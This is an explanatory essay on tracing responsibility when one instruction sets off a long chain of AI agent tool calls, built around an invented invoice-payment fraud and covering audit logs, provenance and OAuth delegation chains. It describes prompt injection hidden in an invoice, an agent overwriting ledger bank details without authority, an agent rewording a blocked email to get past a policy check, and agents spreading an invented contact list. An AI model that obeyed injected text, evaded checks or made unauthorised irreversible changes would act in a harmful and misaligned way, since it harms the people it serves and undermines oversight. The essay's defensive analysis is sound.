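# Attributing outcomes when one instruction to an AI agent sets off a long chain of tool actions

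## One instruction and the actions that follow from it

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop. The model receives a task in ordinary language, chooses a next step, calls an outside program to carry it out, reads the result and repeats until the task appears complete. One sentence from a user can set off dozens of these steps in mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and the user sees few of them. When the outcome is wrong or harmful, someone has to determine which step caused it, on whose authority the agent acted and who is responsible for the damage. Researchers and security engineers call this attribution.

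The need for attribution has grown as agents have become able to do more. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers had built for agents by February 2026. Over the 16 months of the study, tools that change something in an outside system, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads only roughly measure use, but the increase is clear. It matters because a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover, whereas a mistaken search wastes only a little time.

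### How the loop works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a three-stage loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, and observes the outcome before starting again.

The language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. It shows the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a supplier number or an amount. The harness runs the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. A tool call is one such request together with its result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, so that looking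 up a supplier and paying one are both tool calls. Both need permission, even if their consequences differ.

The context is all the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. It consists of the operator's standing rules, the user's instruction, the tool descriptions and the results so far. The trace is the ordered record of all the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results in the run.

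A programmer writes a conventional program, such as one that processes payments, before anyone runs it, and an investigator can later read the code to learn why it did what it did. No such code exists for an agent's task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The agent assembles the search, retrieval and file-writing steps on the spot. In effect, it writes a new program for every request, and the user's sentence is the only description of that program's purpose.

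### An invoice run that goes wrong

One invented case will serve throughout. A finance employee types "pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week". For one of those invoices the agent does the following:

1. It searches the mailbox.
2. It opens an attachment.
3. It sends the attachment to an outside text-extraction service, which returns the supplier's name, the amount and a bank account number.
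4. It looks up the supplier in the company's ledger.
5. It overwrites the supplier's bank account in the ledger with the one on the invoice.
6. It converts the currency through another outside service.
7. It reads the account number back from the ledger and builds the payment.
8. It submits the payment.

The bank pays 48,000 euros to a stranger.

Every call returned a normal result. Only step 8 moved money, but step 5 changed a record that step 7 relied on and that next month's payments will rely on too. An investigator who looks one step back from the payment finds that the account number came from the company's own ledger. The ledger is normally the best source for it, but this number had been there for less than a minute.

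### Candidate causes

The invoice may have been a forgery, made by copying a real supplier's invoice and changing the account number. This fraud is much older than AI and also works on people. With an agent, the attachment can also contain an instruction for the model to update the supplier's record, perhaps in type too small for a person to notice. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in outside data as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents while they run, includes a very similar attack among its examples, so the risk is recognised. In a plain forgery the agent relies on false information, whereas in an injection it follows a stranger's instruction. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because agents have to pick up new instructions as they work, such as those in a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues draw the line by asking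 where the new instruction came from and how far it changed the task.

If the invoice was genuine, the extraction service may have misread it, for example by picking the wrong number from a page with several. The company can see only what it sent to the service and what came back. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, warns that tools may operate outside what an organisation monitors.

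At step 5, the agent had two account numbers in its context, one from the ledger and one from the invoice, and chose to treat the invoice as correct. It could have stopped and asked the employee. A careful clerk would have called the supplier on a number already on file.

The ledger accepted the new account number without any check. Two long-established ideas from security engineering apply here. Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Paying a known supplier requires permission to read the supplier's record, but not to change it. A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every action against a policy before it happens and that nothing can bypass. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a US government security control, adds that it must be tamperproof and small enough for people to analyse and test. A reference monitor in front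 of the ledger could have stopped step 5 if someone had written a rule such as "a second person confirms every change of bank details".

Such rules are hard to write for agents because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the right permissions depend on the task, and nobody knows the task until the user states it. An agent needs write access to one comment box to comment on an entry in a project tracker, but only read access to summarise the same entry. Handling an invoice from a new supplier may require the same write access that allowed the damage here. Leaving the judgement to a language model doesn't solve the problem either, they argue, because an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate checker gets wrong.

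Lastly, the instruction was vague. "Pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week" leaves open whether the agent may take new bank details from an invoice. Agents are useful largely because users don't have to spell everything out, but vague requests can go wrong even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system's rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a result but had not explicitly approved that way of getting it, and the agent could not undo the change.

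These explanations can all be true. Suppose someone forged the invoice, the agent did not ask about it, and the ledger did not require a second approval. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the money would have stayed where it was. Naming one as the cause therefore requires a further standard, such as which one broke a rule or which one the company could most easily have prevented.

### Four separate questions

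An inquiry into the 48,000 euros has to address four questions whose answers are easily confused with one another.

What executed the action? The agent's software did, using an account that the ledger and the bank recognise.

The technical term for whoever authorises an action is principal, meaning a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding paper of the field, defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". An agent system usually has several principals. Surapani and colleagues list the human user, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts and the tools at the end of the chain. Authority should begin with the human and narrow as it passes down the chain. In the invoice run, the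 employee asked for payments and the company, as operator, gave the agent write access to supplier records, but neither decided that this supplier's account should change. The employee may not even have had the right to change it. If so, the agent supplied a power that the employee lacked, a pattern known as the confused deputy. Every call may still have stayed within the agent's permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as typical of attacks on agents, in which the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one.

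What caused it? Here the candidates are the five above, alone or together.

When a run causes a loss, somebody has to bear it, explain it to the auditors and make sure it does not happen again. This may fall to a finance director who had never heard of the run, or to a vendor whose contract covers it.

Reid and colleagues separate the two middle questions. In their terms, causal attribution means finding which agent or step produced an outcome, and principal attribution means finding who authorised the agent's action. Principal attribution fails when several people share the account the agent uses, when an agent serves many users and nobody records whom each task was for, or when the company's identity system does not link the agent to an owner. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can close all these gaps, at least within one organisation. Causal attribution can fail because the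 record is fragmentary, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or because no step was decisive (diffuse causation).

Reid and colleagues attribute both the fragmentary record and the hard-to-find step to poor record-keeping. They are surely right about the fragmentary record, but the invoice run suggests they are wrong about the hard-to-find step. Even if a perfect trace showed step 5 in full detail, the investigators could still disagree about whether to blame the agent that made the change or the ledger that allowed it. Reid and colleagues also call it trivial to identify the agent at fault when only one agent is running. That is true of the invoice run, but it settles very little, because the dispute is about what happened within and around that one agent's run.

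The fourth question is separate because the person who authorizes an action may not be the one who should be accountable for it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated accountability as following from authority, and Reid and colleagues likewise define a principal as the party on whose authority an agent acts and to whom its actions are ultimately attributed. That works when the person who gives an order can foresee roughly what will follow. The finance employee could not foresee step 5, so a company might reasonably decide that someone else should answer for it.

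*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and auditability as the system property that makes this possible. Auditing then means reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is hard to dispute under the paper's definition, because nobody can check compliance with a rule without knowing what happened. The claim applies less to the question of who pays, which a company can settle by contract before the agent acts.

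### What an ordinary access log leaves out

An audit log is a chronological record of events that lets people check what happened in a system. An access log is a simple kind that records which account used which resource and when. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists what a widely used US control requires audit records to contain: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved.

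For step 5, such a record might read: 10:42, ledger, account "invoice-agent", change of supplier bank details, successful. The record for step 8 would be much the same, with a payment in place of the change. Both entries are accurate, and they show that the agent executed the actions, but only because it has its own account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often log an agent's call in a way that can't be distinguished from the user's own action. The log would then show the employee changing the bank details by hand.

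The entry shows that the account had permission to make the change, but not whether anyone wanted it. Non-repudiation, a stricter control, does not establish intent either. As worded in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* for cloud services used by the US government, it requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. The agent is such a process, so proof that it submitted the payment would meet the requirement without showing that the employee meant the money to go to that account.

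The log records even less about causes. No field in the entry for step 5 connects the new account number with the attachment from step 2 or the extraction service's reply in step 3. The entry also doesn't identify an owner who is accountable for the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a procurement agent with very broad permissions, which an attacker exploits through a minor tool in its workflow. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate", and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

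Fuller records would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A computer can record most of these as they occur, but influence has to be inferred. The log can show that the invoice was in the context when the agent overwrote the account, but anyone who concludes that the agent did so because of the invoice has to justify that inference.

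Researchers and engineers have developed four approaches to answering the questions that the access log leaves open, and an organisation can combine them. The first is to attach evidence to each tool call showing who authorised it. The second is to trace data back from the outcome to its source, using provenance graphs that link each item to the items it came from. The third is to test causes directly by running the task again with one thing changed and checking whether the money still goes to the stranger. The fourth is to name, before the task begins, the person or body that will answer for the result, whatever the cause turns out to be.

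## Why each further step makes the outcome harder to attribute

The invoice run has only eight steps. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a single trace may contain dozens or even hundreds. Chu calls assigning responsibility for a harmful action that comes after 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls a genuinely hard problem. A 30-step run is therefore a useful comparison, and the same instruction could easily produce one in a week with four or five invoices.

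Longer runs worsen two of the three problems that Reid and colleagues identify in causal attribution. These are traceability failures, where the record is broken, and classification failures, where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. The third problem is diffuse causation.

### How the record breaks

A handoff is any point where information passes from one component to another, such as from a tool to the agent. The extraction service's reply at step 3, for example, may not identify the document it came from. With one invoice, the investigator can still match the reply to the attachment because they are next to each other in the trace. If the agent sends twelve attachments at once and the replies arrive in a different order, the investigator can no longer match them by their position in the trace.

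People and programs also drop links when they copy or shorten results. Nian and colleagues point out that agents' outputs routinely end up in reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip out details of the run that produced them. A summary can also remove details during the run. If the harness condenses its notes to "supplier details updated where necessary", the reason for step 5 is lost. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, gives the example of a workflow that reduces its components' work to "the agent decided X". Nobody can then tell whether the agent made the decision itself or carried out someone else's.

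One missing record is enough to prevent anyone from tracing an outcome to its origin. According to Surapani and colleagues, every component in the chain has to fill in the field that records where its authority came from. If the final call arrives with that field incomplete, nobody can reconstruct who authorised it.

If each handoff keeps its link to the origin with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n handoffs keeps it with probability p to the power n. At p = 0.95, the link survives 8 handoffs 66% of the time but 30 handoffs only 21% of the time, so an error rate that a company could tolerate in short runs breaks the link in most long ones. At p = 0.99, the figures are 92% and 74%.

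These values of p are only illustrations. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This suggests that links often go missing, but the 28% is a share of organisations rather than handoffs, so it can't be used to estimate p.

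The assumption of independence also often fails. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record's format omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can check the rule, however many events the system logs. A log format with no field for the source document loses the link to that document at every handoff, so the eight-step run is as hard to trace as the 30-step one. A format that fills in the field automatically may keep the link through all 30 steps. The formula fits accidental losses better, such as a truncated reply or a number retyped by hand.

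An investigator can also fill some gaps using the content itself. A bank account number is long enough to be practically unique, so searching the week's attachments for it would probably find the invoice it came from, while searching for an amount of 500 euros might find several invoices.

A tool can make the chain longer than the trace shows. The trace has a single entry for the extraction service, but the service may call other programs, including another language model, before it replies. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill (an add-on that agents can load), which in turn calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call, but not which agent started the task or that the system chose the skill during the run. If the extraction service in the invoice run makes six calls of its own, one after another,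 the chain has 14 links instead of 8, and the company may never learn of the extra calls. At p = 0.95, the chance of keeping the link to the origin falls from 66% to 49%.

Records also tend to leave out failed attempts. When a call fails, the harness may retry it or fall back on a substitute tool. Suppose the extraction service timed out at step 3 and the harness sent the attachment to a cheaper backup, which misread the account number. If the trace records only that the extraction succeeded, the investigator may test the usual service, find that it reads the invoice correctly, and wrongly rule out a misreading.

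A record that leaves out a retry can also hide a breach of the rules. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with different wording, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get round the check. If no retry is recorded, the auditor also can't tell whether none happened or nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly, but they regard the problem as open.

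### Why a complete record is not enough

Even if the trace has none of these gaps, the model still chose each action based on everything in its context. At step 5, that included the employee's instruction, the operator's rules, the search results from step 1, the attachment, the extraction service's reply and the ledger entry, and any of this text may have influenced the overwrite. The search results alone might contain the subject lines of forty unrelated emails, any of which could hide an injected instruction.

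*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes use from dependence. Software can directly log that a step used a document, but no log shows that the step depended on it, meaning that the step would have gone differently without the document. The order of events doesn't prove dependence, and neither does the model's own explanation, which is just more output and may cite a passage that had no effect on the step.

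*AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that reconstructs dependencies from agents' logs, because the raw sequence does not show them. The reconstructions are hard to judge because there is no benchmark yet with known correct answers.

The number of possible dependences grows faster than the number of steps. If any step may depend on any earlier one, a run of n steps has n(n−1)/2 possible dependences, which is 28 for 8 steps and 435 for 30. An investigator who treats them all as real ends up with many false links, a problem security researchers call dependence explosion.

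Several earlier steps may also have caused the outcome together. Perhaps the invoice said that the supplier had changed banks, and the model accepted this only because the supplier's name matched the ledger entry from step 4. In a run of n steps, the last step has n−1 predecessors, and each either contributed or did not. Excluding the case in which none did, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 possible sets of causes. That is 127 sets for 8 steps and about 537 million for 30.

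No investigator would test half a billion combinations. The two counts assume that every earlier step is a possible cause, which is rarely true. Once the investigator knows that the false number entered the ledger at step 5, only the four steps before it can have prompted the overwrite, and the number of possible sets falls from 127 to 15.

*DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for locating the causes of agents' failures, gives an example from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with the decisive step marked. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the resulting count at step 19. Nineteen steps form 171 possible pairs, but tracing this failure requires only two, 12 to 16 and 16 to 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, which matches the benchmark's label. Ruling out steps this way makes the search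 manageable, but each exclusion is a judgement that may be wrong. For example, an investigator who dismissed the mailbox search as irrelevant would miss an instruction hidden in a subject line.

Changes to outside systems add a different difficulty, because they alter how authoritative a piece of information appears. On the invoice, the account number is the sender's claim. After step 5 it is the company's official record, and at step 7 the agent reads it back as a fact. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that store and reuse what they have learned, and describes how "past events become future causes". It recommends looking for the point at which information changed its role, for example from an observation to an instruction. In the invoice run that point is step 5, but it's easy to find only if the ledger keeps old versions. According to Wang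 and colleagues, if a memory store overwrites entries without versioning them, investigators have to infer even that one value replaced another.

A stored change can also affect later runs. If the agent pays a genuine invoice from the same supplier next month, the money will go to the stranger again. The new trace will contain no forgery, misreading or overwrite, and every step in it may be reasonable. The cause is in last month's trace, which may belong to a different agent. A single trace may therefore show only part of the chain.

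Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked the other agents to look it up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. According to Reid and colleagues, the false belief spread through the shared files without any message between the agents. An investigator who read only the agents' messages would have missed how it spread.

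Language models also usually choose their output with some randomness. Given the same invoice and ledger, the agent might overwrite the account in one run and stop to ask the employee in the next. Reid and colleagues note that because identical starting states can lead to different outcomes, evaluators need repeated runs to gather statistical evidence. This randomness makes the cause of a loss less definite. If the agent overwrites the account in three runs out of ten, the forged invoice created a risk, and chance helped decide whether the loss occurred. The effect grows with the length of the chain. An agent that repeats each of its choices nine times out of ten will retrace an eight-step path 43% of the time and a 30-step path 4% of the time, which is one reason replay takes many runs.

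All this means that classification can fail even with a perfect trace. An error may stay hidden for many steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that is discovered only when later steps fail their tests, so an investigator who inspects only the last few steps will miss it. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

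The investigator also has to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that inherited it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the origins of failures in long traces, proposes comparing a suspicious action with the instructions that preceded it. In the invoice run, steps 7 and 8 clearly inherited the false number. Step 5 is harder to classify because the agent introduced the number into the ledger there but had taken it from the extraction service, which may have copied it correctly from a forgery.

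Extra material makes the comparison harder for language models as well as people. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when a language model investigates a failure, redundant or irrelevant text in longer traces can obscure the initial error. This may help explain poor measured accuracy on long traces, but *LongRCA Bench* cautions against treating length as a controlled measure of difficulty. Systems record their steps in different levels of detail, so one may log as five steps what another logs as one, and the benchmarks also differ in their subjects and workflows. The counts of pairs and sets show how many explanations are possible, but they are only a rough guide to how hard it is to find the right one.

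Checking each call separately is not enough, because authorised calls can do harm in combination. *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares them to database queries that are individually safe but can together reveal private information.

### What shortens the chain

Some steps make attribution easier. A step cuts the chain if an investigator no longer needs to know what happened before it.

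A verified checkpoint can shorten the chain that an investigator has to examine. Suppose that after step 22 of a 30-step run, the employee phones the supplier on a number already on file and confirms the bank details. If the payment still goes to the wrong account, the investigator can start from the confirmed details and examine only the remaining eight steps. At p = 0.95 per step, the chance that every link has held rises from 21% to 66%, and the number of possible sets of causes falls from 537 million to 127. The phone call itself may have gone wrong, but that is a much narrower question to investigate.

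A saved copy of the system's state has the same effect only if someone has checked it. Reid and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints during long tasks so that operators can return to the last state known to be good. In the invoice run, a copy made after step 5 would contain the stranger's account number. Restoring it would repeat the error, and an investigation that started there would miss the cause.

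A database can automatically enforce a rule on every change, whatever program or agent requests it. Lin and colleagues asked a language model 20 times to schedule three jobs on three machines. All 20 schedules gave one machine two operations at the same time, and the database's rules rejected every one. Anyone investigating a later fault in that system can rule out double-booked machines without examining how the model arrived at its plan.

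The test is very small, and its result is unsurprising, because databases exist to enforce such rules. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a database can reject a change that conflicts with its existing data, but not an invented fact that is consistent with that data. A rule that checked only the format of account numbers would have allowed step 5.

A typed interface lets two components exchange only named fields, each with a fixed kind of content. Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented travel assistant. A chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. It's hard to say which agent made the mistake. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the empty fields stop the booking and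 show what is missing.

In the invoice run, a strict format for the extraction service's reply would leave no room for a paragraph of hidden instructions. It would still let through a false account number, which has the same form as a true one. It also would not rule out an instruction entering the context at step 2, when the agent opened the attachment itself, because a typed interface rules out causes only in the channel it controls.

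A fresh context works similarly. Reid and colleagues recommend separate contexts for each task and each user, mainly to stop private data from leaking between them, but this also helps investigators. If a new instance of the agent prepares the payment with only the supplier number, the amount and the invoice number, the forty subject lines can't have influenced that part of the work. But the false account number would still reach it through the ledger. In the AI Village, each agent had its own computer and memory, and the invented list spread anyway. A fresh context breaks the causal chain only if someone has also checked any outside records that the new instance relies on.

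*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes another way to divide chains in which agents pass work to other agents, because a user can't reasonably be expected to audit a distant subcontractor. Contracts would set "liability firebreaks" in advance, points where an agent must either assume full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. If the invoice agent had stopped to ask before step 5, the employee could have refused the change, or the record would show that a person had approved it. If the agent had assumed liability instead, it would be clear who answers for the 48,000 euros, but the investigator would still have to trace the account number through the same steps.

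## Tie every action to whoever authorised it

It is easier to establish who authorised the 48,000 euro payment than what caused it, because finding the cause means considering many possible combinations of earlier steps. Each tool call either carried valid authority or didn't, and that authority can be traced back through one link per handoff. The forty subject lines in the agent's context are not part of that chain.

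Attribution by authority therefore establishes on whose behalf an action ran, without having to explain what caused the model to choose it. A computer can check this using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. Companies already have much of the necessary infrastructure in their login systems, permission lists and access tokens. Because the check happens before the action, the system can also refuse any call that nobody authorised.

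### A program with two masters

The theory grew out of cases in which ordinary software misused its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in its home directory, where the billing records were also kept. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

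Hardy asks who is to blame and finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

Tymshare's first fix let the compiler "switch hats", or declare which authority it was using for a request. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would pass the compiler a capability for one output file. A customer with no right to write to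 the billing file would have no capability for doing so.

If the finance employee may request payments but not change supplier records, the invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. With capabilities, the company could have given the agent one reference for reading the supplier's record and another for submitting a payment, and step 5 would have failed. Capabilities work less well when the task requires write access. At Tymshare the customer chose the file, whereas here the model chose both the record and the new number, relying on an invoice from outside. A capability for the correct record would not stop the model from entering a wrong number in it.

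### Recording who acts for whom

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic of delegation built on the relation "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, anyone who receives a statement from A may proceed as though B had made it. For example, an employee's encryption key speaks for the employee. A principal can let any other principal speak for it, and the relation carries through a chain, so a server can trace a message to a person through several keys and machines.

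Plain "speaks for" hands over all of a principal's authority and hides the intermediary. Compound principals solve both problems. "B for A" is B acting on A's behalf. "B quoting A", written B|A, is B reporting that A said something, which gives B no authority by itself because B may be mistaken or lying. With E for the employee and G for the invoice agent, a delegation consists of two statements:

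1. E says (G|E ⇒ G for E).
2. G|E says (G|E ⇒ G for E).

The employee makes the first statement to permit the delegation, and the agent makes the second to accept it. Together they let a server treat any request the agent makes while quoting the employee as coming from "G for E". Lampson and colleagues insist on the acceptance because the agent adds its own authority to the employee's and should not do so by accident, as Hardy's compiler did.

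The ledger can then give "agent for employee" different rights from either party alone. In the researchers' example, an accounting program requests a file from a server, and the file's access list lets the program read it when running on an approved machine for one named user. A company could likewise let the employee change bank details by hand but let the agent only read them.

The logic also helps auditors, because each decision to grant access comes with a formal proof, built from a small number of rules, that the server can store in its audit trail. Lampson and colleagues describe the result as a complete account of what access the system granted and why. Here "why" covers only facts about keys, delegations and group memberships, not the requester's reasons.

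The system was practical even on the hardware of the time. It was the default for 50 researchers, and renewing a certificate every 30 minutes took less than 0.001% of a machine's time. But its access lists could not yet contain compound principals, which was an important gap between the software and the theory.

### How authority passes from one program to the next

The modern counterpart is OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without the person's password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, which is data the service accepts as evidence of permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extended this to chains of programs, each of which can exchange the token it received for one suited to the next service.

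Suppose the invoice agent passes the preparation of the payment to a second agent, which calls the company's payment gateway, which calls the bank. At each exchange:

1. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf it is asking. For a delegation it typically adds an actor token, which represents whoever will do the acting.
2. It can name the service where it will use the new token and the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
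3. The server validates the tokens and applies the company's policy. The employee's token may contain a list of who may act for the employee, which the server can consult.
4. The server issues a new token with a scope and, usually, an expiry time. One example in the standard gives a token a lifetime of 60 seconds.
5. The program presents the new token to the next service, which decides whether to carry out the request.

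The new token can support either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the employee, so the service cannot tell the program from the person, while a delegation token identifies both the employee and the program. Attribution requires a delegation token, but Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorisation server whether to issue one.

By the time the gateway calls the bank, authority has passed through three handoffs: from the employee to the invoice agent, from there to the payment agent, and from there to the gateway. Without the issuer and expiry time, the contents of the gateway's token would be:

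```json
{
  "aud": "bank",
  "sub": "finance-employee",
  "scope": "submit-payment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-gateway",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payment-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "invoice-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field names the service that should accept the token, and the first "sub" field names the person whose authority it carries. Each "act" field, or actor claim, identifies a program that acted for that person. These fields are nested, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost, so an investigator reads the chain from the inside out.

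When the bank decides whether to accept the payment, the standard requires it to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The bank can therefore refuse a payment because it comes from this gateway or is made on behalf of this employee, but not because the invoice agent was involved earlier. Lampson and colleagues' logic is stricter. The chain of delegations in a request must match an entry on the access list link by link, so a chain with an extra link fails.

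A history that no service relies on can also go unchecked. The authorisation server must validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A faulty or compromised program could combine the employee's token from one task with an actor token from another, and the server might then sign a record of a delegation that never happened. A list of permitted actors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the same agent may be permitted to work on several of the employee's tasks.

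### Narrowing the authority at each handoff

A program further down the chain usually needs fewer permissions than the one before it. The invoice run might use tokens like these:

| Holder | Where the holder can use its tokens | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Mailbox, ledger, payment gateway | Read mail, read supplier records, submit payments |
| Payment agent | Ledger, payment gateway | Read supplier records, submit payments |
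| Payment gateway | Bank | Submit payments |

None of these tokens permits a change to a supplier record, so the ledger would have rejected step 5.

A permission request that lists several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. Suppose an agent needs to read the mailbox and write to a payment log. If it requests "read" and "write" at both services in one token, it also requests permission to write to the mailbox. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

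Token exchange allows narrowing but does not enforce it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, and leave the choice to each deployment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, would make narrowing compulsory. Existing policy software, Tallam argues, typically reduces a chain to its most recent caller and so discards the information needed to judge whether the whole chain confers the authority. In the proposed design, the authority of an agent is the intersection of the permission sets along its chain:

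C_effective = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Only unexpired permissions count. If the employee can read supplier records and request payments, and the agent can also change the records, the intersection of their permissions excludes changing the records. The agent can then no longer use a permission that the employee lacks, which removes the confused deputy problem. Tallam, who works for the company Kamiwaza, reports that a prototype calculated the narrowed authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Those trials tested only the policy software, and Tallam leaves testing with live agents to later work.

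Always limiting a program to the intersection of its own permissions and its caller's would block some legitimate actions. In Hardy's story, Tymshare's compiler needed to write to a statistics file that customers could not write to, so under this rule it could never have recorded the statistics. Lampson and colleagues likewise note that a database server may have to act on its client's authority in normal operation and on its own during recovery. Programs therefore sometimes need to act on their own authority, and every such exception brings back the problem of establishing which authority a call used.

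### The state of agent identity standards

Much current work adapts these building blocks to agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. NIST considers OAuth and SPIFFE (a standard for giving programs their own identities) good foundations for this.

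It also points to newer specifications that address some of the gaps. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than a fixed scope, so a company could permit "pay this supplier up to 50,000 euros" instead of "submit payments". Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls so that the authority narrows at each step.

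Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, deal with the actor chain itself. One of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to describe actors in several kinds of token and to classify each actor by the kind of entity it is. The April version expired on 1 November 2026.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) address the unchecked history in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They note that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. The June 2026 version defines six profiles, some for chains that participants merely declare and others for chains that a recipient can verify. The profiles also differ in whether they disclose the full chain, a subset of it or a single actor.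 A company might not want its bank to see the names of its internal agents, and Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data as possible into tokens. But a bank that sees less of the chain can contribute less to an inquiry. The June version expires on 17 December 2026, and neither proposal is yet a standard.

NIST's work is also unfinished. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks what information an agent's identity needs and whether that identity should be fixed or depend on the task. A fixed identity would let an investigator compare an agent's behaviour over months, while one created for a task would connect each action to a particular instruction.

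On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them and reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses. Under the tenets, an agent has an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions go into a tamper-evident log, a kind of record examined in a later section. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still inviting comments, with a draft project description to follow. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

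Reid and colleagues also say that controls for agents depend on agent identity standards, which they list among the gaps. Chains that cross between organisations raise further problems, which a later section covers.

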